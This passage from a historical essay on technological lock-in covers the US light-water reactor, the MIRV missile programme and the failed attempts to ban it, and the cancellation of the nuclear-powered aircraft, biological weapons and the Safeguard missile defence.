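| 1966 | 21 | 10 | 992 |
| 1967 | 31 | 9 | 1,004 |
| 1968 | 16 | 10 | 2,007 |

By the end of 1967, utilities had ordered 63 reactors in five years, based on experience with nine running reactors that averaged about 110 megawatts. Cowan notes that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with a full year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average order that year was for 926. The buyers were relying on forecasts. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, said in 1966 that the new plants would undercut coal by 25%. Plants that utilities bought without a fixed price came into service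 six to eight years later and cost two to three times the turnkey prices.

### Which pressures favoured light water

Several forces pushed nuclear power forward in these years, but only some favoured one design. The naval programme favoured light water because it determined Shippingport's design and trained the firms that later sold power plants. Westinghouse designed both the submarine reactor and Shippingport, and the Navy also brought a third manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, into light water. General Electric's version, in which the water boils inside the reactor, supports Cowan's argument less strongly because it also drew on boiling-water experiments that the Commission ran for itself from 1953.

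Subsidies were less selective than procurement. The Commission spent about $12.7 billion (in 2010 dollars) on civilian power reactors between 1954 and 1972, including some on rivals to the light-water reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the damages a reactor owner would have to pay after an accident. Westinghouse and General Electric had told Congress they would not sell reactors without such protection, but the cap covered every kind of reactor.

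State regulation also helped to sell nuclear plants in general. Regulators let a utility pass higher costs on to its customers and earn a return on whatever it had invested, so an expensive plant could raise the utility's permitted profit. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) calls this a de facto insurance policy for trying an experimental technology.

The suppliers' pricing created a commercial market for the light-water reactor the Navy had chosen. This worked because General Electric and Westinghouse were rich enough to absorb the losses and had a design ready to sell. General Atomics, which made a gas-cooled reactor, also offered turnkey terms near the Oyster Creek price, but its first demonstration plant was not finished until 1967.

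American export policy then helped spread the light-water reactor to Europe. Euratom, the atomic energy organisation of six western European countries, signed an agreement with Washington in 1958 for help in building power reactors, and the American subsidies applied only to types that had been tested in the United States. France had hoped that Euratom would spread the French gas-graphite design. According to Cowan, American orders persuaded Europeans that light water had made a breakthrough, and Europeans' willingness to abandon a home-grown design persuaded American utilities that they had chosen well.

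Cowan attributes part of the lock-in to learning, arguing that each completed plant makes the next one cheaper. The evidence for this is thin. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that the first plant a builder completes cuts the cost of later ones by 12%, and the second by a further 4%. But the average cost of American plants, after inflation, rose by about 14% a year between those begun in 1966 and those begun in 1975. Adoption of the light-water reactor mostly made buyers more confident, with little basis except one another's orders, whereas in Arthur's model a technology gains because adoption improves it.

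### Did a worse design win?

Cowan's case against light water rests largely on how the reactors performed later. In international figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had a higher average load factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce running at full capacity all year. Averaging by country narrows the gap, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran their light-water plants very well, but doesn't close it. Cowan also cites Canadian estimates of generating costs that favour Candu, a heavy-water reactor. These estimates depend on the load factor assumed, and some come from Ontario Hydro, the utility that owned most of the Candu reactors. Good management at the utility may also have made Candu look better than it was.

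Cowan admits that none of this proves light water inferior. He defines the better technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit had it survived, and nobody can observe how heavy water would have done with the money and the hundreds of plants that light water received. Engineers at the time could not rank the designs either. A 1954 comparison estimated the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for boiling water, 6.5 for a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, 6.8 for pressurised water and 10.3 for sodium-graphite. Its compiler warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

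Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) argue instead, in *Innovation Pathway Study*, written for the US Department of Energy, that light water won because it worked best when the Commission tried it against the others. Of the 22 American experimental power reactors they list, 14 were of other kinds. Among the demonstration plants that followed, the sodium-graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, suffered equipment failures, and the Commission abandoned the concept in 1964. The organic-cooled plant at Piqua, Ohio, started two years late. Fermi, a breeder near Detroit, partly melted down in 1966.

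This is strong evidence against sodium and organic coolants, which were troublesome. It is weaker evidence against heavy water and gas, which other countries operated successfully. The designs were also very unequally prepared, since light water had a naval prototype at full power in 1953 and a fleet of ships to learn from, while the rival demonstration plants were often the first of their kind at any useful size.

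Britain and France built gas-graphite reactors first, and that design also had military origins. They chose it because they had already used it to make plutonium for bombs, and because it ran on natural uranium, so they didn't have to depend on American enrichment plants. In France, the state electricity company came to favour light water on cost, while President de Gaulle stood by the French reactor. He resigned in April 1969, and his successor approved the switch to light water that November. The cost gap may have been partly artificial, since American suppliers in the mid-1960s quoted prices well below what the plants cost to build.

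Britain kept to gas-graphite reactors for longer. In 1965 it chose an improved version over an American boiling-water reactor, but the first station ordered, Dungeness B, did not generate electricity until 1983. By then the government had turned to pressurised-water reactors, though it completed only one, in 1995. Britain gave up on the improved gas-graphite design at about the time it began to work, and those reactors later ran reliably.

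Canada kept its heavy-water design. It had worked with heavy water since the war, mined its own uranium, and had neither an enrichment plant nor factories that could forge a large pressure vessel. It also had a single state developer and a publicly owned utility, Ontario Hydro, that bought reactors in series. Together, the two could support a separate design at home for as long as both wanted it, which no single American utility could have done.

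Gas-graphite reactors were probably more expensive than light-water reactors in the 1960s. Heavy-water reactors seem to have been as good as light-water reactors, and to have lost because light water reached the largest market first. Nobody has shown that the world gave up a clearly better reactor, and if this account is right, the loss was modest, perhaps some reliability and a different set of accident risks.

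### When the others could no longer catch up

General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966. Over the next year and a half, utilities ordered another 44 plants without price guarantees. This is the clearest sign that the American market could no longer be redirected, because buyers kept choosing light water after suppliers stopped subsidizing it. Montgomery and Quirk give other reasons for the rush, such as rising coal costs and a wish to avoid depending on one fuel. Those reasons explain why utilities wanted nuclear power, but not why nearly all of them chose light water.

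A rival supplier would then have had to offer comparable guarantees, and the suppliers' losses of about $1 billion on 13 plants suggest what these would have cost. Oyster Creek took six years from order to operation, so a full-size competing plant had to be ordered by about 1960 to be running when the rush began in 1966. A smaller one, built as fast as Shippingport, could have been ordered as late as about 1962, but neither deadline attracted any notice.

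The people in charge did not think the matter was closed either. They saw light water as an interim machine because they expected uranium to run short and breeders to be needed. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, recalls working at the Los Alamos laboratory when the Commission dissolved its reactor division. From about 1968 Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who had led the Shippingport team, put nearly all the Commission's reactor research into a sodium-cooled breeder. Research on the other types stopped, and eventually so did the laboratories' safety studies, including work on the loss of cooling water. The breeder programme failed, and by then little else was under development. The warnings that reached the trade press in 1967 concerned money. The president of the National Coal Association, who had an obvious interest, said General Electric's own annual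 report showed coal to be more competitive than the turnkey prices implied.

The 1953 objections were better founded. McLain and Hafstad could not have named a superior reactor, so the choice does not count as an avoidable error under Liebowitz and Margolis's test. But they asked for a comparison lasting only a few months, at a time when Hafstad guessed the whole project would cost $100 million and the Argonne laboratory was already studying alternatives for about $2 million a year. Wendy Allen of the RAND Corporation drew a similar lesson from the period in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (1976), which advised against concentrating all development on one project and warned that national prestige distorts technical choices.

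American utilities had a chance to reconsider the light-water reactor after orders dried up in the 1970s. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that utility executives surveyed about future plants asked for simpler and safer designs but rejected any radical departure from proven technology, preferring to improve light-water reactors.

| Date | The light-water reactor in the United States |
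|---|---|
| First commitment | 1948, when Westinghouse received the contract for the submarine reactor; June 1953 for civilian power |
| First warning | May and June 1953, from McLain and Hafstad, before the commissioners decided |
| Closing | Between June 1966 and the end of 1967; about 1960 for ordering a full-size rival in time |
| Reversal | None; a rival would have needed guarantees on the scale of the suppliers' $1 billion loss, and utilities later chose to stay with light water |

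## How testing closed a negotiation: multiple-warhead missiles, 1962 to 1975

The multiple-warhead missile became hard to stop once engineers finished testing it, because neither superpower could then check whether the other had deployed it. This was an earlier stage than with the light-water reactor, whose rivals American utilities shut out by ordering plants. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear weapons in November 1969, while the American missile tests were under way. Their first agreements, in May 1972, did not limit multiple-warhead missiles.

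### What several warheads change

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. Later missiles dropped a cluster of warheads around one target, an arrangement called the MRV. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at its own target. After the main engines burn out, a small powered platform called the bus carries the warheads and changes course before releasing each one. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* traces the bus to space vehicles of the early 1960s that put several satellites into different orbits.

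Putting several warheads on each missile makes it more attractive to strike first. Suppose two countries each keep 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and one of them attacks, aiming two warheads at each silo. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decision, cites a calculation that a 50-kiloton warhead accurate to an eighth of a mile has a 62% chance of destroying a silo of moderate strength. The chance that two such warheads destroy the silo is then 1 − 0.38², or about 86%.

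| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos destroyed | 428 | 856 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 999 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 572 | 432 |

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles leaves the victim with more than half its force, but if each carries three, the attacker ends up with more than twice as many warheads as the victim. Each government can see that the other would gain this advantage by attacking first, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first, or to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack.

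The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which could still have retaliated. American officials disagreed in the early 1970s about how much the danger to silos mattered, according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. National Security Council staff thought submarines would deter an attack anyway. The Secretary of Defense's office feared that a president who had lost the land-based missiles could answer only by striking Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American cities.

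### Why the Pentagon wanted it

The concept of MIRVs dates from 1962. In *MIRV*, a formerly classified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Buchonnet (1976) gives two main reasons for adopting them. The list of Soviet targets was growing, and the Soviet Union was developing missile defences. MIRVs also helped Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, who had capped the number of land-based missiles, eventually at 1,054, while the armed forces asked for more. Several warheads on each missile would cover the extra targets without new silos. He also opposed building a large American missile defence, and MIRVs helped to show that an attacker could overwhelm one.

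The armed services were slower to want MIRVs. An influential part of the Air Force preferred one large warhead to several small ones, and civilian officials reportedly had to persuade the military of the advantages. In 1963 the Navy began work on a successor to its Polaris submarine missile that could reach defended cities. In November 1964 the Pentagon told the Navy to add MIRVs and better guidance, which would also let the new missile, Poseidon, attack silos. President Johnson approved the programme in January 1965.

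The physicist Herbert York concluded in 1972 that no administrative decision could have stopped the weapon's development, because several lines of work had led to it. *The Origin of MIRV* objects that York treated developing a weapon and deploying it as one step. Soviet engineers had released a second vehicle from a satellite during their early Venus probes, yet they did not go on to build a MIRV. York may well have been right that engineers would have learned how to build one. But the president had to approve deployment and Congress had to fund it, and either could have refused.

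### The stage that outsiders could watch

Before an armed force can rely on a MIRV, it has to flight-test the missile to confirm that the bus sends warheads along separate paths. Foreign radars and satellites can observe these flights. Once the missile is in its silo, a cover hides the warheads, and outsiders can't tell whether there is one or three. Inspectors would have to remove the cover to count them, and the Soviet Union had long refused inspections of its military sites. Each side could therefore check a ban on testing from a distance, but not a ban on deployment once testing was complete. Proposals to limit AI development also depend on finding a stage that outsiders can observe.

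American officials understood this before the first test. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American archives, reports that in January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. In the summer of 1968, an assistant secretary of defence argued for delaying the tests in the Department of Defense's *MIRV Testing*, a memorandum to the Secretary, because once they had taken place "there would be no way to ban them" without very intrusive inspection. Postponing full flight tests to the end of the year would cost the Air Force $5–10 million and the Navy nothing, without delaying deployment for either service.

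The Pentagon's research office objected that the United States could negotiate from a stronger position after the tests. The first flight took place on 16 August 1968. Days later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks planned for that autumn did not begin. The rejected delay would have cost at most a thousandth of the estimated $10 billion to $20 billion for the whole MIRV programme. The delay might still have achieved nothing, since the talks it was meant to protect did not start for another fifteen months.

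In July 1969 a panel set up by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, studied what a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles would have to cover. Perez sent Kissinger its findings in *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban*. The panel found that the ban would have to cover every kind of multiple or manoeuvring warhead and the mechanisms that release them. Compliance would be easier to check if both sides used agreed test ranges, announced launches in advance and kept transmitting flight data by radio. If the Soviet Union finished its tests before a ban, the panel saw little prospect of finding out how many Soviet missiles carried MIRVs.

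### Whether the line had already been crossed

Members of Congress were meanwhile trying to stop the tests. By mid-June 1969 the Air Force had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more over the following year. That summer 113 members of the House sponsored resolutions for a joint halt, and a subcommittee heard 15 witnesses on them. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, argued in effect that a halt might come too late. The Soviet Union had been testing its largest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads, and Foster saw no way to rule out that the three-warhead system was ready to deploy. He said the Soviet Union might finish developing it with ground tests alone.

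Foster also told the subcommittee that he knew of nobody in the intelligence agencies who believed the Soviet tests were complete. Its report, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), found "no firm evidence" that either country had passed the point of no return, though the subcommittee expected the remaining time to be short. The subcommittee worried that a country might cheat by releasing only one warhead from a missile built for several, or by hiding a test in a cloud of metal strips that confused radar. It therefore wanted a halt to come with agreed rules on how both sides launched missiles.

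Foster turned out to be wrong. The SS-9's three warheads were not independently aimed. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974 or 1975, on newer missiles that first flew in 1972 and 1973, so in 1969 it was still at least three years from flying the kind of missile Foster feared it might already have.

The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of former senior officials and scientists under the lawyer John McCloy, came to the opposite conclusion from Foster. In June 1970 it told Nixon that on-site inspection would add very little to American confidence in a MIRV ban. In a letter of 1 December it advised that the United States could monitor Soviet flight tests well enough without inspectors if the Soviet Union stopped testing before its warheads became more accurate. The committee pointed out that Washington had never offered a test ban without demanding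 inspections. It proposed a temporary standstill in which the Soviet Union would stop testing and the United States would restrict its own deployment, and called this possibly the "last chance" to prevent Soviet MIRVs.

Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that the Soviet delegation had shown no sign of serious interest, and that Soviet deployment might already have begun. He promised to consider the committee's points in a review of American missile programmes. The committee was more accurate than Kissinger about the state of the Soviet programme, but by then the United States had been deploying MIRVs for six months, so a standstill would have required the Soviet Union to stop testing a weapon that the United States already had.

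### Talks that left the weapon out

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the talks, had proposed in June 1969 that both countries "stop where we are", with no more missile launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs. His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, enough to aim three at every American silo. Nixon barred Smith from presenting the plan. At the first meetings, in Helsinki in November and December 1969, neither delegation raised MIRVs.

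In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate suspension of deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. When the talks resumed in Vienna that month, the two governments made incompatible proposals.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

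Under the American terms, the United States could have stockpiled a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while the Soviet Union could not have begun testing its own. Under the Soviet terms, the Soviet Union could have caught up in testing, and nobody could have checked what it built. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added the inspection demand because he knew the Soviets would refuse it. Kissinger's memoirs support this. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes him as writing that the offer would create a "positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

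The first Minuteman missiles with MIRVs went into service in June 1970, and Poseidon followed in 1971. The agreements of May 1972 limited missile defences and capped the number of launchers, but not the number of warheads on each. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". With launchers capped, the obvious way for either side to add to its force was to put more warheads on each launcher.

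### Reasons that came and went

Officials gave different reasons for the programme at different times. Foster told the Senate in 1968 that planners had first wanted MIRVs to cover more targets, because they had found in 1961–62 that they had more targets than missiles. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, said in March 1969 that the programme was not a response to the Soviet missile defence around Moscow, because Congress had been funding MIRVs before anyone knew of that defence. Yet Foster presented MIRVs to the House that year mainly as insurance against a larger Soviet defence. He added that MIRVs could be negotiated over if no such defence appeared, and in 1970 he argued that they would strengthen the American position in the talks.

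The 1972 treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each. This removed most of the need for MIRVs as insurance against Soviet defences, but the United States traded away none of them in return. On 4 March 1974 Senator Stuart Symington asked James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, why the country needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defence. Schlesinger answered that it did not, and that "we would not deploy it" in that case. Michael Krepon, who collected these statements for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls the answer odd. The United States had been deploying MIRVs for nearly four years, and it continued until 550 Minutemen carried them. Schlesinger said research on them guarded against a Soviet breach of the treaty. He also told the committee that day that submarine missiles were no longer primarily weapons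 against cities, which suggests that covering military targets had been the more lasting reason for MIRVs.

The MIRV programme continued at full size after losing the reason its sponsors had put first, which points to organizational interest. A change of emphasis alone would prove little, since a useful weapon can have several honest justifications. The interest had grown with the programme. Air Force officers who had resisted small warheads in the early 1960s had come to depend on them by 1970 to modernise their missiles. Kissinger later described the Pentagon as passionate about MIRVs and lukewarm about missile defence. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared for the White House, gave another reason for keeping MIRVs, which was that the United States had no other offensive programme under way.

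Rivalry with the Soviet Union also mattered. Soviet factories built 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs were the only affordable answer while many members of Congress opposed defence spending. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon attributes MIRVing mainly to the Soviet build-up and the wish to target Soviet forces, and doubts that domestic interests can explain why the arsenals grew so large. Rivalry probably explains the size of the arsenals better, but organizational interest helps to explain why the loss of the official argument made so little difference.

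### Whether either government wanted a ban

Kieninger regards Nixon's first year as a unique opportunity. The two countries were close to parity, American tests were incomplete, Soviet tests had not begun, and both countries could have watched for violations. The opportunity lasted 22 months, counting from the first American test flight to the first deployment, and Nixon was in office for 17 of them.

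Krepon thinks there was little chance of a MIRV ban, because hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapon and the two governments designed their proposals to avoid agreement. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled Kissinger joking that it was clever of the Soviets to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a ban and strict limits on missile defence and then won Soviet agreement.

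The evidence about the White House is strong, since the documents show Nixon and Kissinger working to avoid a ban. The evidence about Moscow is much thinner. Soviet negotiators wanted to keep testing, but nobody offered them a test ban without inspections, so it is a guess that they would have refused one. Each American test flight also gave them less reason to accept, because a ban would have frozen them further behind. The best time for a ban was therefore before August 1968, while neither side had a lead to protect and Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support one.

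The window was hardly open for Nixon and Kissinger, because they would not have accepted the political consequences of a ban. It was open until mid-1970 for Smith and most of the Senate, but they lacked the power to act. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, a mistake was avoidable if officials knew enough to foresee the harm and had a feasible alternative. Officials did know enough, but nobody can show that a feasible alternative existed, because that depended on how the Soviets would have answered an offer that Washington never made.

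### Regret and partial removal

Kissinger told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon finds the remark disingenuous, because in July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum explaining that Soviet MIRVs would endanger American silos. In 1972 Kissinger had assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the agreement. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) cites estimates that each country had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles in 1975, and that by 1980 the Soviet number had reached 5,630 while the American number had not changed. In 1983 Kissinger wrote that the only adequate solution was to seek to eliminate multiple warheads.

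The removal of multiple warheads was slow and incomplete. In the 1980s the United States limited its force of ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles to 50. START II, a treaty signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. The Air Force withdrew the last Peacekeeper in 2005, and in 2010 the Obama administration decided to return every Minuteman to a single warhead. Submarine missiles kept multiple warheads. Russia still had about 1,100 warheads on 331 land-based missiles, and by 2016 China had begun to deploy MIRVs of its own.

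| Date | MIRVs |
|---|---|
| First commitment | Late 1964, in the Pentagon's budget review; Johnson approved the programme in January 1965 |
| First warning | January 1967, the State Department experts' proposal to ban tests; in the summer of 1968 the Pentagon memorandum named MIRVs and the price of a delay |
| Closing | August 1968 for a ban that left neither side ahead; June 1970 for one that did not touch deployed missiles |
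| Reversal | Partial, on American land-based missiles only, from the 1980s to the decision of 2010, after a Soviet build-up to 5,630 warheads on land |

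## Weapons programmes stopped after years of spending

Years of spending do not always make a weapons programme unstoppable. The United States kept deploying MIRVs after officials had lost their main argument for them, but it ended three other programmes in the same period. It gave up a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961, before it had flown, and biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a stockpile. Four days after a missile defence system became fully operational in 1975, the House of Representatives voted to close it.

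Each of the three programmes had some of the five things that might have protected it from being stopped: a working product, a doctrine that needed it, a service or industry that depended on it, the lack of a substitute, and a rival thought to be building the same thing.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946 to 1961

A nuclear-powered aircraft could in theory fly from an American runway to any target in the world and return without refuelling. General Electric's design passed air straight through the reactor, which heated it as burning fuel would in an ordinary jet engine. Pratt & Whitney's design used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine. Both needed heavy shielding for the crew and materials that stayed strong at very high temperatures.

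The Army's air arm funded the nuclear aircraft programme's first study in May 1946. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the programme, records a September 1948 forecast that success would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. In a 1963 review, the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the total spent at $1,040 million, split almost equally between the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission. General Electric had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, and a converted B-36 bomber with ordinary engines had carried a working reactor on test flights to study shielding, but nobody had built a prototype nuclear-powered aircraft.

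The sponsors never settled what the aircraft was for. In December 1948 the Commission asked the Pentagon what military value such an aircraft would have, and got no answer until March 1951. Between 1952 and 1961 the programme had eight successive objectives. In 1955 the Air Force wanted a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power and burn ordinary fuel for a supersonic dash to the target. The government cancelled that version in December 1956 because its predicted weight kept rising and the dash kept getting shorter.

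The Navy wanted a seaplane for attack, minelaying and reconnaissance. In December 1957 it proposed putting a reactor into a British flying boat to achieve an early flight. The Air Force objected, and that month asked for an early flight of its own, while admitting that it had not decided whether the eventual weapon would be a high-altitude bomber, a low-level bomber or a missile carrier. President Eisenhower turned down both plans. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the Pentagon's civilian leaders that nuclear-powered aircraft had considerable potential but that they could not state a military requirement for them.

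By then the United States had a substitute in intercontinental missiles, which first went on alert in 1959 and had no crew to shield. A Pentagon study found that a nuclear aircraft would be little better than one burning ordinary fuel. Herbert York, who later concluded that no decision could have stopped MIRVs, was the Pentagon's research director at the time. He reported that the programme had spent some $900 million and was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

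Fear of the Soviet Union did not save the aircraft either. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, a congressional subcommittee appealed to Eisenhower to support it. General Electric studied an engine design published in a Soviet book and found the figures realistic, but saw no sign that anyone was building the engine.

The government had already tried to stop the programme once. In March 1953 the Air Force's scientific advisers recommended halving it, and in April the National Security Council decided that national security did not require it. According to the Air Force Materiel Command, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson cancelled the planned nuclear flight of a B-36. But the contractors carried on with money left over from earlier years. In December the Air Force told the Commission that an intercontinental bomber was a requirement of the highest priority,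 and within a year the programme was larger than before.

Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, cut funding for the nuclear-powered aircraft by about half and left open which of its two engines would survive. Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) then proposed ending work on both engines and the airframe. Kennedy treated the $1 billion already spent as a sunk cost, and argued that a first flight would cost at least another $1 billion and that a militarily useful aircraft was still "very remote".

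More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the atomic aircraft. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported protests from makers of airframes, engines and electronics. L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011) recalls that General Electric publicly disputed Kennedy's reasons for cancelling it. But General Electric and Pratt & Whitney made most of their engines for ordinary aircraft, and no Air Force unit yet flew the atomic one or had trained for it.

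Stopping the programme recovered almost none of the money spent on it. The auditors counted about $17 million of buildings and equipment that the programme had hardly used, including a hangar in Idaho for an aircraft that never arrived. Research on reactors and heat-resistant materials continued under the Commission, with about $20 million in funding in the first year.

### Biological weapons, 1943 to 1969

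The biological programme had gone much further. The US Army opened its research centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1943, and by the late 1960s it had a stockpile of germ weapons. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a very large scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson helped to organise a petition against the weapons, and by 1967 more than 5,000 scientists had signed it. American use of herbicides in Vietnam drew further criticism. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review, and Nixon ordered one in May 1969. Henry Kissinger, who managed it, also consulted Meselson after the two met by chance at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The review took six months, involved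 every relevant agency and found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. On 25 November Nixon promised never to use them, ordered the destruction of the stocks and limited research to defence.

Germ weapons take days to make people ill, and their reach depends on the wind, so a commander could hardly plan a battle around them. The United States had nuclear weapons for destroying cities. No branch of the armed forces stood to lose much from ending the programme. The Army's Chemical Corps, which had run it for most of its history, kept its chemical weapons, and defensive research continued at Fort Detrick, where Nixon also established a cancer research centre. The Army had produced the germs at its own arsenal, so no large private manufacturer depended on orders for them.

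The review in Issues in Science and Technology gives a less flattering explanation. Biological weapons were cheap, and American planners feared that hostile poorer countries would acquire them to offset American nuclear weapons. On this account, Nixon's announcement was meant to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having. The two explanations differ on whether officials believed their own finding, but in both, the United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones.

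The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The White House accepted this for weapons it had already given up, although in 1970 it had insisted on inspections for a ban on MIRVs, which it wanted to keep.

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly continued its offensive programme. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* cites Russian president Boris Yeltsin's later admission that the programme had continued throughout the Cold War. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The danger therefore remained after the United States ended its own programme. American intelligence about Soviet work was limited in 1969, so Nixon was not relying on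 Soviet restraint. He had judged the weapons useless whatever the Soviet Union did. A government that thought it needed to match a rival would have found the decision much harder.

### Safeguard, 1963 to 1976

Safeguard, a working system at an operational base, used nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. The long-range Spartan was designed to hit them above the atmosphere, and the faster Sprint to hit any that got through, after air resistance had stripped away the lightweight decoys. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) draws on Nixon's archives to explain why the United States abandoned the system after spending more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

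The missiles and radars came from a programme called Nike-X, which Robert McNamara started in 1963 after refusing to deploy the Army's earlier design. McNamara doubted that defending the population would be worth the cost. A 1964 Pentagon study calculated that keeping 70% of Americans alive in a nuclear war would cost at least $2 for every $1 the Soviet Union spent on overcoming the defences, and that keeping 90% alive would cost $6. President Johnson overruled him in 1967, partly because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of leaving the country undefended. The result was Sentinel, a light defence against the few missiles China might one day have. Many of its sites were near big cities, and residents protested.

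In March 1969 Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved the first sites to Minuteman missile fields, but the equipment hardly changed. Each site still relied on one large radar to guide its interceptors. That was adequate against a few Chinese missiles, but a Soviet attack could destroy the radar and leave the site useless. The components did well in tests, but few experts thought the tests resembled a real attack. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minutemen from an all-out strike. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the White House that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little.

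Congress nearly stopped Safeguard in August 1969. The Senate split 50 to 50 on a key vote, and the Vice-President, Spiro Agnew, broke the tie in the programme's favour. Adam Yarmolinsky, an opponent who had worked for McNamara, warned that the production line would create its own momentum, but support fell because the officials who favoured Safeguard disagreed about its purpose. Nixon wanted it to protect the population, and Laird wanted it to protect the missiles. Meanwhile, American negotiators offered the Soviet Union a limit of one site each, around the capitals, although the administration had not asked Congress for money to build one in Washington. By January 1971 Kissinger was complaining in private that they were "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

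A 1974 protocol cut the number of sites the 1972 treaty allowed each country from two to one. The United States kept its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, with 100 interceptors. Even if every interceptor had destroyed a warhead, more than 95% of the roughly 2,200 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles would have got through. Supporters could no longer present Grand Forks as the first of twelve sites.

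The Grand Forks missile defence site became fully operational on 28 September 1975. The House voted to deactivate it on 2 October, after Pentagon witnesses had confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it. The Senate agreed in November but kept one long-range radar, and the Army withdrew the system in February 1976. Few people in the Army or industry defended it. The Army was focused on Vietnam and Europe, its missile defence agency preferred a new design, and Bell Laboratories wanted to stop working on missile defence.

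Past spending may have delayed the end of Safeguard. In February 1974 James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the system would run at full capacity for only a year, but the government still finished building it. Nixon later said he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and the negotiations are a better reason for building it than its performance. Spinardi doubts that this was Nixon's only purpose, because he pressed to defend the population even when that lost him votes in Congress.

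The argument over missile defence continued after the closure. President Reagan revived the idea in 1983, and President George W. Bush approved a new system in 2002. By then, the US feared attacks from countries with far fewer missiles. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

### What the programmes lacked

| | Nuclear aircraft, 1961 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Safeguard, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
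| Working product | No | Yes | Yes, though inadequate against a large attack |
| Doctrine that needed it | No | No | None that its supporters agreed on |
| Dependent service or industry | 7,000 contractor staff, but no service | One research centre, which got other work | Very little by 1975 |
| Substitute | Missiles and ordinary bombers | Nuclear weapons | Submarines and bombers that could strike back, and a treaty limiting Soviet defences |
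| Rival doing the same | Feared, without evidence | Suspected | Yes, around Moscow |

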